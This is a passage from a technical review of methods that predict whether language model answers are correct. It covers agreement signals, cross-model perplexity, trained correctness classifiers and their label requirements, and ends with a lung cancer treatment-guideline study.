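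Agreement between models can predict correctness less well than one model's agreement with itself. Kumar and colleagues asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, and compared agreement between models with one model's agreement across five prompts. Agreement between models had the higher average AUROC for the smaller models (0.692 against 0.661), while agreement across prompts had the higher average for the larger ones (0.772 against 0.704). With only six datasets, neither difference was statistically significant. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of different models answered a set of competition problems more accurately than repeated runs of one model, but the panel's agreement predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. A meta-classifier can use both signals as features.

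### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Computing cross-model agreement requires the second model to write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer instead, and measure how much that answer surprises it:

1. The first model answers the question, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).
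2. The second model processes the question and this answer together. At each position in the answer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One pass covers all positions, and the second model writes nothing.
3. A program looks up the probability that the second model gave to each token the first model actually wrote, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities.

With p_v for the second model's probabilities and y₁ to y_T for the answer's tokens, the cross-model perplexity is

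$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose the first model answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. If "1942" is a single token and the second model gives it a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 1/0.01, or 100. With a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1.

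Cross-model entropy comes from the same pass. It is the average entropy of the second model's probabilities at each position, so it measures how unsure the second model is about what should come next:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid \text{question}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\log p_v(w \mid \text{question}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here w runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the second model gives "1941" a probability of 0.98 and "1942" 0.01, the perplexity of "1942" is 100 but the entropy is only about 0.1. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten different years, including "1942", the perplexity is 10 and the entropy is 2.3. High perplexity with low entropy means that the second model puts most of its probability on a different answer, while high entropy means that it is uncertain.

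Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA with and without a passage containing the answer, and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also tried two more expensive signals: whether the second model's own answer matched the first's, and semantic entropy over ten runs of the first model. For pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, the mean AUROCs were:

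| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Match with the second model's answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

On MMLU, one reading by the second model was almost as informative as the second model's own answer. The perplexity from that reading also beat the entropy of the first model's token probabilities, by 0.727 to 0.595 over all pairs. On trivia questions without a passage, the first model's entropy was the better signal, by 0.779 to 0.750.

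The second model's answer was far more useful on GSM8K, but its score of 0.898 overstates the practical benefit because in several pairs the second model was much stronger than the first. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved 90% of the problems and was paired with a model that solved 24%. Comparing answers with such a strong model is close to comparing them with an answer key, and a user who had that model would probably use its answers instead.

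Perplexity can also be a poor predictor of correctness. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on trivia answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, gave an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share. But equal strength isn't always a problem. On MMLU, the same Qwen model's perplexity on answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, gave an AUROC of 0.896.

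Both measures need the second model's token probabilities but only the first model's text, so an open-weight model could score a closed model's answers. A correct answer may have high perplexity because its wording is unusual, though this matters less when the answer comes from a fixed list of treatments.

### Model identity

The same level of agreement can mean different things for different models. In Ding's audit, for example, high agreement was better evidence for GPT-4.1 mini's answers than for GPT-4.1's. A classifier that only sees the agreement has to give both models the same probability. Including model identity lets it use a separate formula for each model m:

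$$\text{logit}(p) = a_m + b_m \times \text{agreement}$$

The logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The intercept a_m captures how accurate model m is, and the slope b_m captures how informative its agreement is. The intercept is easiest to interpret if agreement is measured relative to its average, because a_m is then the logit of the probability of a correct answer at average agreement.

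Take an average agreement of 0.7 and two invented models. Model A has an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 6, and model B has an intercept of −0.4 and a slope of 1:

| Run agreement | Probability for model A | Probability for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

An agreement of 0.9 is good evidence that an answer from model A is correct, but only weak evidence for model B, whose answers at that level of agreement are still more likely to be wrong than right.

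The classifier gets one column per model, with a 1 for the model that answered and 0 for the others. The weights on these columns are the models' intercepts. Giving each model its own slope requires a second set of columns, with the agreement in place of the 1. With eight models, that makes 16 weights to estimate, compared with nine if all the models share a slope.

Two clinical studies show why a classifier needs the intercepts. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, gave five models the same 13 electrocardiograms five times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest chance-corrected agreement between runs (0.727) but the lowest accuracy (52.3%), while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 had the lowest agreement (0.030) and the highest accuracy (64.9%).

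Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, ran ten models three times on each of 48 invented patients. The model Hy4-preview gave identical answers in all three runs for 85.4% of the patients, more than any other model. But on the 36 patients in the main analysis, it had the lowest agreement with the expert consensus, at 49.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for the highest, at 63.0%. Across the ten models, the correlation between repeatability and agreement with the experts works out at −0.07, so repeatability is almost no help in predicting which of these models is more accurate.

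Neither study shows that repeatable models are worse. Thirteen electrocardiograms are too few to rank five models, and always giving the most common label would have scored 75.6%, higher than any of the models. The chance correction can also make a model that nearly always answers "normal" look unrepeatable. In the cancer study, the differences in accuracy between models were not statistically significant, and some models ran at a temperature of 0 while others did not allow that setting. But a classifier with run agreement as its only feature would tend to give Hy4-preview's answers the highest probabilities of being correct, which the data do not support.

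These comparisons between models also don't measure the slopes b_m, which have to be estimated by comparing correct and wrong answers from the same model. A model can answer consistently and be inaccurate overall, while its rare disagreements can still be used to identify which answers are wrong.

A developer may give the classifier each model's score on a public benchmark instead of its name. The score is the same in every row for a model, so it still identifies the model unless two models tie. A classifier made of decision trees can use the score to single out each model. A logistic regression with one weight for the score is more restricted, because each model's intercept can only change linearly with the score. To measure how well a classifier works without model identity, a developer has to remove every feature that is constant for each model, including benchmark scores, as well as the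 name.

A ninth model has no column to identify it. If the software sets all the model columns to 0, the classifier still produces a probability, but it may be for the wrong model. Developers often drop one model's column to make that model the baseline, in which case the new model is treated as the baseline model. A benchmark score could be used for the new model instead, but the line that converts scores into intercepts would be fitted to only eight points. Leaving one model out of training would test whether that line can be trusted.

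### Generalized Correctness Models

Xiao and colleagues tested on a much larger scale whether one classifier can learn from many models' answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight models' responses to MMLU questions, with about 10,000 examples per model. Each example contained the question, the name of the model that answered, its full response and whether the response was correct. The resulting classifier, called a Generalized Correctness Model, estimates the probability that a new response is correct.

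Like a model judge, it reads the question and the answer and can use its own knowledge of the subject. It does not use agreement between runs.

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained separate classifiers, each on one model's answers. The general classifier beat them on all eight models, with an average gain of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. Some of the AUROCs, including those for two models whose answers it had never seen, were:

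| Model that answered | Classifier trained on that model only | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (unseen) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (unseen) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general classifier was trained on examples from all eight models, while each separate classifier was trained only on its own model's examples, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Still, the general classifier predicted an unseen model's correctness as well as a classifier trained on that model, which is a strong result. Giving the model's name as text in the prompt is also one way around the problem of the undefined identity input, because the classifier can process a name it never saw in training, such as "Phi-3-mini". Most of the information it needs is in the question and the answer.

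Xiao and colleagues trained the general classifier with and without the model's name to measure how much the name helps. They first cut each response down to the chosen option, because the classifier might otherwise identify the model by its style. Removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Without names, the general classifier still beat the separate ones, which reached 74.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.810. The name therefore helped modestly on MMLU, where the classifier can often answer the questions correctly itself. Xiao and colleagues expect that the name may matter more where the classifier has little subject knowledge. A logistic regression on agreement scores is such a case, since it has no subject knowledge.

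Accuracy rose when the classifier was given the chosen option along with the question, and rose again when it was given the full wording of the response. Adding the option raised accuracy by 7 points for the general classifier and 4 for the separate classifiers, which suggests that the ability to check answers against the classifier's own knowledge carries over from one model's answers to another's.

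The general classifier transferred less completely to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a classifier trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its probabilities were off by 0.105 on average, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA classifier. Adjusting them with labels from 5% of the TriviaQA examples reduced the error to 0.031.

When fine-tuning is impossible, including past examples in a large model's prompt can help. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five past questions most similar to the new one, with their answers and labels. Its AUROC for judging Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

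These results all used about 80,000 labelled responses. The lung cancer study has 121 patients and eight model configurations, or 968 rows, which is far too few to expect the same results from fine-tuning. A logistic regression on a few features is more realistic at that size.

### Other models' confidence and the wording of the answer

If a model's confidence reflects little about its own particular strengths, other models' confidence should predict its success about as well as its own does. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models on six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could solve a problem, yes or no. On each benchmark, they then picked one or two typical models, asked each one 20 times, and used the share of yeses as its own confidence.

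They compared this with two alternatives. The first was a consensus, the average of all the models' yes-or-no judgements about themselves. This differs from cross-model agreement, because the models are not comparing answers. The second was a logistic regression on simple features of text, such as length and the number of words like "maybe", "wait" or "stuck". One version read the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence, and another read the question and its attempted answer. The AUROCs for predicting correctness were:

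| Benchmark and model | Own confidence | Consensus | Classifier on confidence reasoning | Classifier on attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
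| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

The consensus beat the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows and nearly tied in the other. At least one text classifier beat it in every row except the last. The attempted answer contains information the model lacked when it judged its confidence, so the classifier on confidence reasoning is the fairer comparison. That classifier won in four rows and lost in three.

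Moran and Whiting also examined cases in which one model predicted that it could solve a problem and another predicted that it couldn't. The model that predicted success was barely more likely to do better, and among models of similar overall accuracy this small advantage disappeared on most benchmarks. The exception was mathematics, where reasoning models often solved the problem while assessing whether they could. Models' yes-or-no judgements seem to reflect mostly how hard a question looks for language models in general. A meta-classifier can get that information from any model, but has to learn each model's accuracy from labelled cases.

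## Training the classifier on labelled cases

A developer who wants a meta-classifier for a particular task starts from past cases and works through six steps:

1. Collect cases for which an expert has recorded the right answer.
2. Run each language model on every case several times, with the same prompt, temperature and number of runs as in later use.
3. Compute the features, such as run agreement and cross-model agreement, without using the ground truth.
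4. Compare each output with the expert's answer to get its correctness label.
5. Fit the classifier's weights to these rows.
6. Freeze the weights. For a new case, repeat steps 2 and 3 and put the features into the formula.

Nearly all the time and money goes into getting the expert's answers and running the language model. Fitting a logistic regression to a thousand rows takes less than a second on a laptop.

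### Fitting a logistic regression

With features x₁ to x_d and weights w₀ to w_d, a logistic regression gives the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)}}$$

The sum in the exponent is the logit of p. Suppose that fitting has produced these invented weights:

$$\text{logit}(p) = -3 + 3 \times \text{run agreement} + 2 \times \text{cross-model agreement}$$

Three outputs would then get the following probabilities:

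| Run agreement | Cross-model agreement | Logit | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

One model repeats the last output in every run, and no other model supports it. It would rank first on agreement between runs alone, but here it ranks below an answer with weaker agreement and some support from other models.

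Fitting means finding the weights that minimise a loss, usually the cross-entropy. With y for the label and n for the number of rows, and with a penalty at the end, it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

A row with a predicted probability of 0.86 adds 0.15 to the summed loss if the output is correct and 1.95 if it is wrong, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Each row also adjusts the weights in proportion to y − p, the label minus the predicted probability. At a probability of 0.86, this difference is 0.14 for a correct output and −0.86 for a wrong one. Six correct rows therefore balance one wrong row, and at that ratio 86% of the outputs are correct.

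The penalty is called regularization, and it matters most when labels are few. For example, in a set of 30 training rows, every output with a run agreement of 0.8 or more might happen to be correct and every other output wrong. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as the weight on run agreement grows, so the fitted probabilities end up near 0 just below the cut-off and near 1 just above it. Thirty rows are too few to justify that certainty. The penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how strongly that term counts.

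The version above, called L1, can set a weight to exactly zero, which drops that feature. A common alternative, L2, penalises the squares of the weights and shrinks them all without dropping any. Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the classifier on part of the training data with several values of λ and keep the value that works best on the rest.

### Which output the label describes

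The label can record whether the most common answer is correct or whether a single run's answer is correct, and these are different prediction tasks. Suppose a model answers treatment A in seven of ten runs and treatment B in the other three. If A is right, the majority answer is labelled 1, but a run picked at random from the ten has only a 70% chance of that label. If B is right, the majority answer is labelled 0, but a random run still has a 30% chance of being correct.

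A developer who labels single runs needs a feature that can differ between runs of the same case. Bouchard and Chauhan use the share of further answers that match the original answer. If most further answers are A, an original answer of B would score low on this measure. Semantic entropy would be the same for A and B because it measures only the spread of answers across the runs.

Mbacke and colleagues label one answer, sample 20 more, and calculate their variation scores from those 20 alone. If the 20 agreed with each other but not with the labelled answer, the scores would still indicate perfect agreement. This is probably rare, because the labelled answer is generated by choosing the model's most likely word at each step.

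The safest choice is to label the output the user will see. If a hospital shows doctors the most common recommendation from several runs, the developer should mark that recommendation as correct or incorrect. The developer then needs a rule for ties, such as when five runs split 2, 2 and 1.

### The model's record on similar questions

Agreement features don't capture what a question is about, although a model may be reliable on one topic and poor on another. In August 2026, Mbacke and colleagues at Layer 6 AI and TD Insurance accounted for topic by using the model's past record on similar questions. They set aside some of their labelled questions as a reference set. For each remaining question, they found the 20 most similar reference questions using an embedding model, which converts texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They then looked up which of those 20 the language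 model had answered correctly.

The classifier receives the 20 labels, the 20 similarities, and the mean and standard deviation of each set, 44 numbers in total. If the language model got 15 of the 20 right, the mean label is 0.75. The classifier also receives existing uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, which measure how much the sampled answers to the new question vary.

Mbacke and colleagues fitted an L1 logistic regression and a random forest, and reported the better of the two. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can use combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. They also tested a cheaper classifier that needs no repeated sampling. It uses the model's stated confidence and its record on similar questions, but no variation scores. The AUROCs were:

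| Model and question set | Stated confidence | Best variation score | Full classifier | Without repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, CommonSense QA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4.1, SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, CommonSense QA | 0.697 | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.711 |
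| GPT-4.1 mini, Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SciQ | 0.837 | 0.702 | 0.874 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SimpleQA | 0.640 | 0.790 | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, CommonSense QA | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.710 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, Natural Questions | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, SciQ | 0.769 | 0.719 | 0.843 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.725 | 0.755 | 0.662 |

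Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and SciQ contains four-option science questions. The full classifier beat both baselines in 11 of the 12 rows, but its average lead over the better baseline was only 0.03. The two baselines often differed by much more, up to 0.24 on SciQ, so the classifier's main benefit may be that developers don't have to know in advance which signal suits the task. On Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, the classifier also beat both baselines on all three question sets tested, by 0.004 to 0.034.

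The comparison slightly favours the classifier. In several rows its AUROC is higher than either the logistic regression's average or the random forest's, which suggests that the researchers picked the better of the two separately in each of their five repetitions. If they picked it using the test questions, that inflates the results, though probably by less than 0.01 in these rows. The two models scored within about 0.01 of each other in every row except GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, where the random forest scored 0.774 and the logistic regression 0.747.

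The classifier without repeated sampling improved on stated confidence by only 0.015 on average, so the record on similar questions seems to add little to stated confidence. On SimpleQA, leaving out repeated sampling lowered performance by about 0.09 to 0.14. The researchers did not report a test that kept the variation scores and removed the record.

The paper names two limitations. A developer has to train a new classifier for each dataset, and the reference set must be large enough to contain questions that resemble each new question. The paper describes retraining as a minor problem because most applications serve a single domain. A small dataset is a bigger obstacle. With 121 patients, the 20 most similar cases would be a sixth of the dataset, so their mean label might be little more informative than the model's overall accuracy.

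### A weighted average of scores

Bouchard and Chauhan, of the health company CVS Health, combine signals with a tuned average instead of a regression. With s₁ to s_K for the individual scores, each between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

The scores can come from repeated runs, token probabilities or model judges. An optimiser tests different weights for these scores on a set of graded answers and keeps the weights that give the highest AUROC.

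The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 reports tests of four language models on six question sets. The tuned average had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. This comparison is demanding because the best single score differed between question sets, and a developer would not know beforehand which one it was.

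An early version of the paper, which used two models and 1,000 questions per set, also reports that most of the single scores outperformed a logistic regression that combined them. This is surprising, because the regression could match any single score's ranking by setting the other weights to zero. It may have done worse because several scores measure nearly the same thing, and a regression can give such scores large weights with opposite signs. The tuned average can't do this, because its weights can't be negative. Logistic regression did well in the studies by Mbacke and colleagues and by Pedapati and colleagues, so its poor result here was probably due to the set-up.

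The tuned average also has no intercept, so it can't lower every score for a model that is usually wrong. Its output can be used to rank answers, but it is not the probability that an answer is correct.

### Pinocchio

Running a model several times on each question multiplies the compute needed. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that needs only one answer, which it processes once, together with the question and the names of the benchmark and the model that answered. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. The answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The classifier chooses between a token for "correct" and a token for "incorrect", and the score is the probability it gives to "correct".

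Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.863 on 1,953 answers to new questions. Stated confidence reached 0.610 alone and 0.649 when combined with the answer's length. (A summary box in the paper gives the comparison as 0.88 against 0.65.) A version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the larger one.

A classifier could score well on such a mixture by recognising hard questions. To rule this out, Hayes and colleagues took the 397 test questions that some of the seven models answered correctly and others incorrectly. A classifier that ignored both the answer and the name of the model that gave it would score all answers to a question equally, giving an AUROC of 0.5 within each question. Pinocchio averaged 0.726. When the researchers swapped answers between models but kept the original model names in the input, the scores still followed the correctness of the answers, with an AUROC of 0.705.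 Pinocchio's scores therefore depend on the answers themselves, although the fall from its overall AUROC of 0.863 to 0.726 suggests that question difficulty accounts for a good part of the overall result.

The benchmark's name also helps the classifier. Removing only the model's name lowered the AUROC to 0.850, and removing both names lowered it to 0.813. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 88% across benchmarks, so the benchmark's name alone is a strong predictor of whether an answer is correct. Within single benchmarks, where the name is the same for every question and can't help, the average AUROC was 0.793, with 0.958 on LiveBench and 0.653 on GPQA. A hospital using the classifier for only one task would also lack this help.

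Hayes and colleagues also compared Pinocchio with agreement between ten runs of Llama-3.1-8B on 700 hard questions. Pinocchio scored 0.811, agreement 0.477 and semantic entropy 0.476. These figures are a poor guide to how well agreement would work on a short answer such as a treatment, because the researchers report that the program that grouped the runs by meaning failed on answers of several paragraphs. It had been trained on pairs of short sentences. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.740 with the same program.

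### Ninety-eight dental exam questions

Susanto, Pranawiyana and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals*, trained a classifier on far fewer labels, using 98 multiple-choice questions from an exam in prosthodontics, the branch of dentistry that replaces missing teeth. GPT-4o and OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b answered each question five times, and the label recorded whether the majority answer was correct. The classifier's two features were the agreement among the five answers and the log probability of the token that named the chosen option.

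With so few questions, the researchers tested by leaving one out: they trained on 97 questions, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 98. They did so separately for three prompts, which asked for an answer only, an answer followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by an answer. The AUROCs were:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.573 | 0.643 |
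| Answer, then explanation | 0.484 | 0.591 |
| Explanation, then answer | 0.822 | 0.736 |

The prompts changed which features were useful but made no significant difference to accuracy, which stayed between 72% and 77%. The token probability barely correlated with gpt-oss-120b's correctness unless the explanation came first. The model was nearly certain of its chosen option in most cases, so the probability varied too little for the classifier to learn much from it. A developer who reorders the prompt after training may therefore need to retrain the classifier, even if the language model's accuracy hasn't changed.

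It is unclear how much of the difference in AUROC is real. GPT-4o got 23 questions wrong with the second prompt, and with that many errors, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07. Sampling error alone could explain the gap between 0.484 and 0.573, but not the gap between 0.484 and 0.822.

Another result suggests that the scores are unstable. Susanto and colleagues used the same two features to predict whether GPT-4o's explanations contained errors, then added those predictions as extra features. This raised the AUROC for the second prompt from 0.484 to 0.763, even though the predictions were hardly better than guessing and contained no new information. The researchers attribute the gain to random noise.

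*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) explains that leaving one question out can by itself push an AUROC below 0.5. If the features are useless, the classifier predicts the share of correct answers in its training data. GPT-4o got 75 of the 98 questions right. When a correct answer is left out, 74 of the other 97 are correct and the prediction is 0.763. When a wrong answer is left out, 75 of the other 97 are correct and the prediction is 0.773. Every wrong answer therefore scores higher than every correct one, and the AUROC over all 98 predictions is 0. Features with some information weaken this effect, but it may have lowered the AUROC of 0.484.

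The best classifier was 7 percentage points more accurate at deciding which answers to trust than simply trusting them all, a difference of seven questions. For GPT-4o with the second prompt, the classifier did worse than trusting every answer, by two questions.

### How many labelled cases a classifier needs

The number of labelled answers needed to train the classifier depends mainly on how many weights it has to fit. Pedapati and colleagues trained a logistic regression with about ten features on 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled answers. Averaged over their 16 pairings of a model with a question-answering set, the AUROC works out at 0.851, 0.863 and 0.879 respectively, so 250 labels gave most of the benefit of 1,000.

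A classifier that reads text needs many more labelled examples. When Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on text questions only, its AUROC rose from 0.690 with 500 examples to 0.730 with 1,000 and 0.791 with 2,500.

The number of cases with the rarer label limits what a classifier can learn, since a thousand correct answers and five wrong ones contain little information about errors. A crude rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer label for each weight in the classifier. By this rule, the dental study's 23 to 27 wrong answers per condition are enough for two weights. A model that matches the oncologists for 36% of 121 patients gives about 44 correct answers, enough for four weights. Pooling eight models gives more rows, but the rows for one patient resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of rows from different patients.

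### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes pull the classifier's predicted probabilities toward 0.5 without reversing how it ranks outputs. If a tenth of all labels are flipped at random, outputs that are correct 90% of the time are labelled correct only 82% of the time, and the classifier learns to predict 0.82. The same mistakes in the test data make a classifier look worse than it is. With equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.74.

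Labelling errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because they can make a classifier look better than it is. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that a factor that biases both the labels and the scores distorts AUROC rankings. They found that answer length has this effect in practice. If a grader that counts overlapping words tends to mark long answers as wrong, any score that falls with length will seem to predict correctness. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to rate long answers as less likely to be correct. Of the seven grading methods they compared, model judges had the least length bias.

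In the study by Pedapati and colleagues, the labels and features could share a bias. They label an answer by its word overlap with the reference, and several of their features use the same formula to measure overlap between the model's own answers. They acknowledge that this way of grading is prone to error, and as a check they regraded their summarization results with GPT-4. The classifier's AUROC rose in all four tests, for example from 0.77 to 0.81, so shared bias does not seem to explain its performance there. With either way of grading, the classifier beat the simpler scores on summaries by one model, Pegasus, but not on summaries by the other, BART. The researchers report no such check for the question-answering sets, where the classifier's results were strongest.

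## The classifier for lung cancer guideline recommendations

Unell and colleagues, of Microsoft and Stanford University, trained their meta-classifier on recommendations for real patients from two American health systems. The patients had non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer. The researchers judged the recommendations against the treatment guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark that turns NCCN guidelines into multiple-choice questions, describes the guidelines as decision trees. Each tree starts with key clinical facts, such as symptoms and test results, and branches by set criteria until it reaches a recommendation.

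The researchers first converted the lung cancer guideline into a tree that software can read. They converted some pages by hand, then gave these to OpenAI's o3 model as examples for converting the rest. The tree has 3,302 nodes and is at most eight levels deep. The researchers used software to check its format, but no clinician reviewed its content. The physicians who supplied the ground truth worked from the same tree, so a mistake in it could make an answer count as correct even if the guideline recommends something else.

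### What the physicians recorded

Thirteen physicians traced 121 patients through the tree. Twelve were board-certified oncologists and one was still training in the specialty. They averaged 13 years of clinical experience. Each patient's notes averaged about 55,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 words. For each patient, the physician wrote down the sequence of nodes that led to a treatment, or to the furthest point that the notes supported. The physicians' time for one pass through the 121 cases cost about $47,000. The answers included 82 different paths and 48 different treatments, so each treatment appeared in only two or three cases on average.

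Physicians were instructed to record the path the patient's care had followed, and to mark it as non-compliant if it departed from the guideline. If the patient had not yet reached a treatment, they were to give the path the guideline recommends. A model that applies the guideline perfectly can therefore get a correctness label of 0 for a patient whose own doctors departed from it. Unell and colleagues warn that actual treatments make poor ground truth, because they also reflect patients' preferences and which drugs are available.

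Two physicians independently annotated 11 of the patients and chose the same treatment for seven (64%). Two of the four disagreements involved care that departed from the guideline. Without those two cases, the physicians agreed on seven of nine.

These cases give a rough idea of how many annotations are wrong. If both physicians were right whenever they agreed, and one of them was right whenever they disagreed, then four of the 22 annotations were wrong, or 18%. The researchers settled disagreements in meetings, but the other 110 patients have one annotation each, and at that rate about 20 of those would be wrong. The estimate is imprecise because seven agreements in 11 cases are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

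Unell and colleagues treat the physicians' agreement as a realistic upper bound on how well a model can do. A perfect model could score higher, because two physicians disagree if either makes a mistake. Under the assumptions above, a perfect model would match a single physician 82% of the time.

### How often the models matched the physicians

The best of the eight model configurations fell far below either figure. The table gives how much their paths overlapped with the physicians' paths, how often they recommended the same treatment, and how strongly run agreement on the treatment correlated with accuracy:

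| Model | Path overlap with physician | Same treatment | Correlation of run agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.455 | 33.9% | 0.472 |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.483 | 36.4% | 0.935 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.441 | 32.2% | 0.866 |
| o3 | 0.477 | 36.4% | 0.795 |
| o4-mini | 0.433 | 33.9% | 0.491 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.388 | 29.8% | 0.923 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.419 | 35.5% | 0.129 |
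| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.174 | 11.2% | 0.789 |

Llama is clearly the weakest. The other seven are too close to rank, since the best and worst of them differ by only eight patients and each percentage has a standard error of about four points. The average is 31%, so about 300 of the 968 rows have the label 1.

The true accuracies may be somewhat higher than the measured ones. With 48 possible treatments, a model that gives the right answer will rarely match a wrong annotation, so annotation errors mostly make correct outputs look like mistakes. If 18% of the annotations are wrong, a model that matched the physicians for 36% of patients was right for about 44%. A classifier trained on these labels would learn probabilities that are too low.

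### Features and proxy benchmarks

Two features measure how much each model's ten runs per patient agree on the treatment and how much their paths overlap. For cross-model agreement, Unell and colleagues used the share of models that generated the same path. This is stricter than agreement on the treatment, because two models that reach the same treatment by different steps count as disagreeing.

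The eight configurations include GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. For a GPT-5 row, two of the seven other configurations are also GPT-5, so part of the cross-model agreement is closer to agreement between runs of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama have no near-duplicates in the set.

The last group of features consists of scores on six proxy benchmarks, which estimate a model's accuracy without expert annotations. For two of them, a language model starts from a path through the guideline and writes notes for an invented patient who would follow it. In one benchmark, the model writes the notes directly. In the other, it first fills in a structured patient record and discards any record that does not lead back to the intended path.

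Both versions then go through the same filter. A language model reads the finished notes and derives a path. If it derives the intended path, the case stays in the benchmark. Otherwise, the model is shown both paths without being told which was intended, and the case stays only if the model picks the intended one. This second check keeps hard cases whose solution is easy to recognise.

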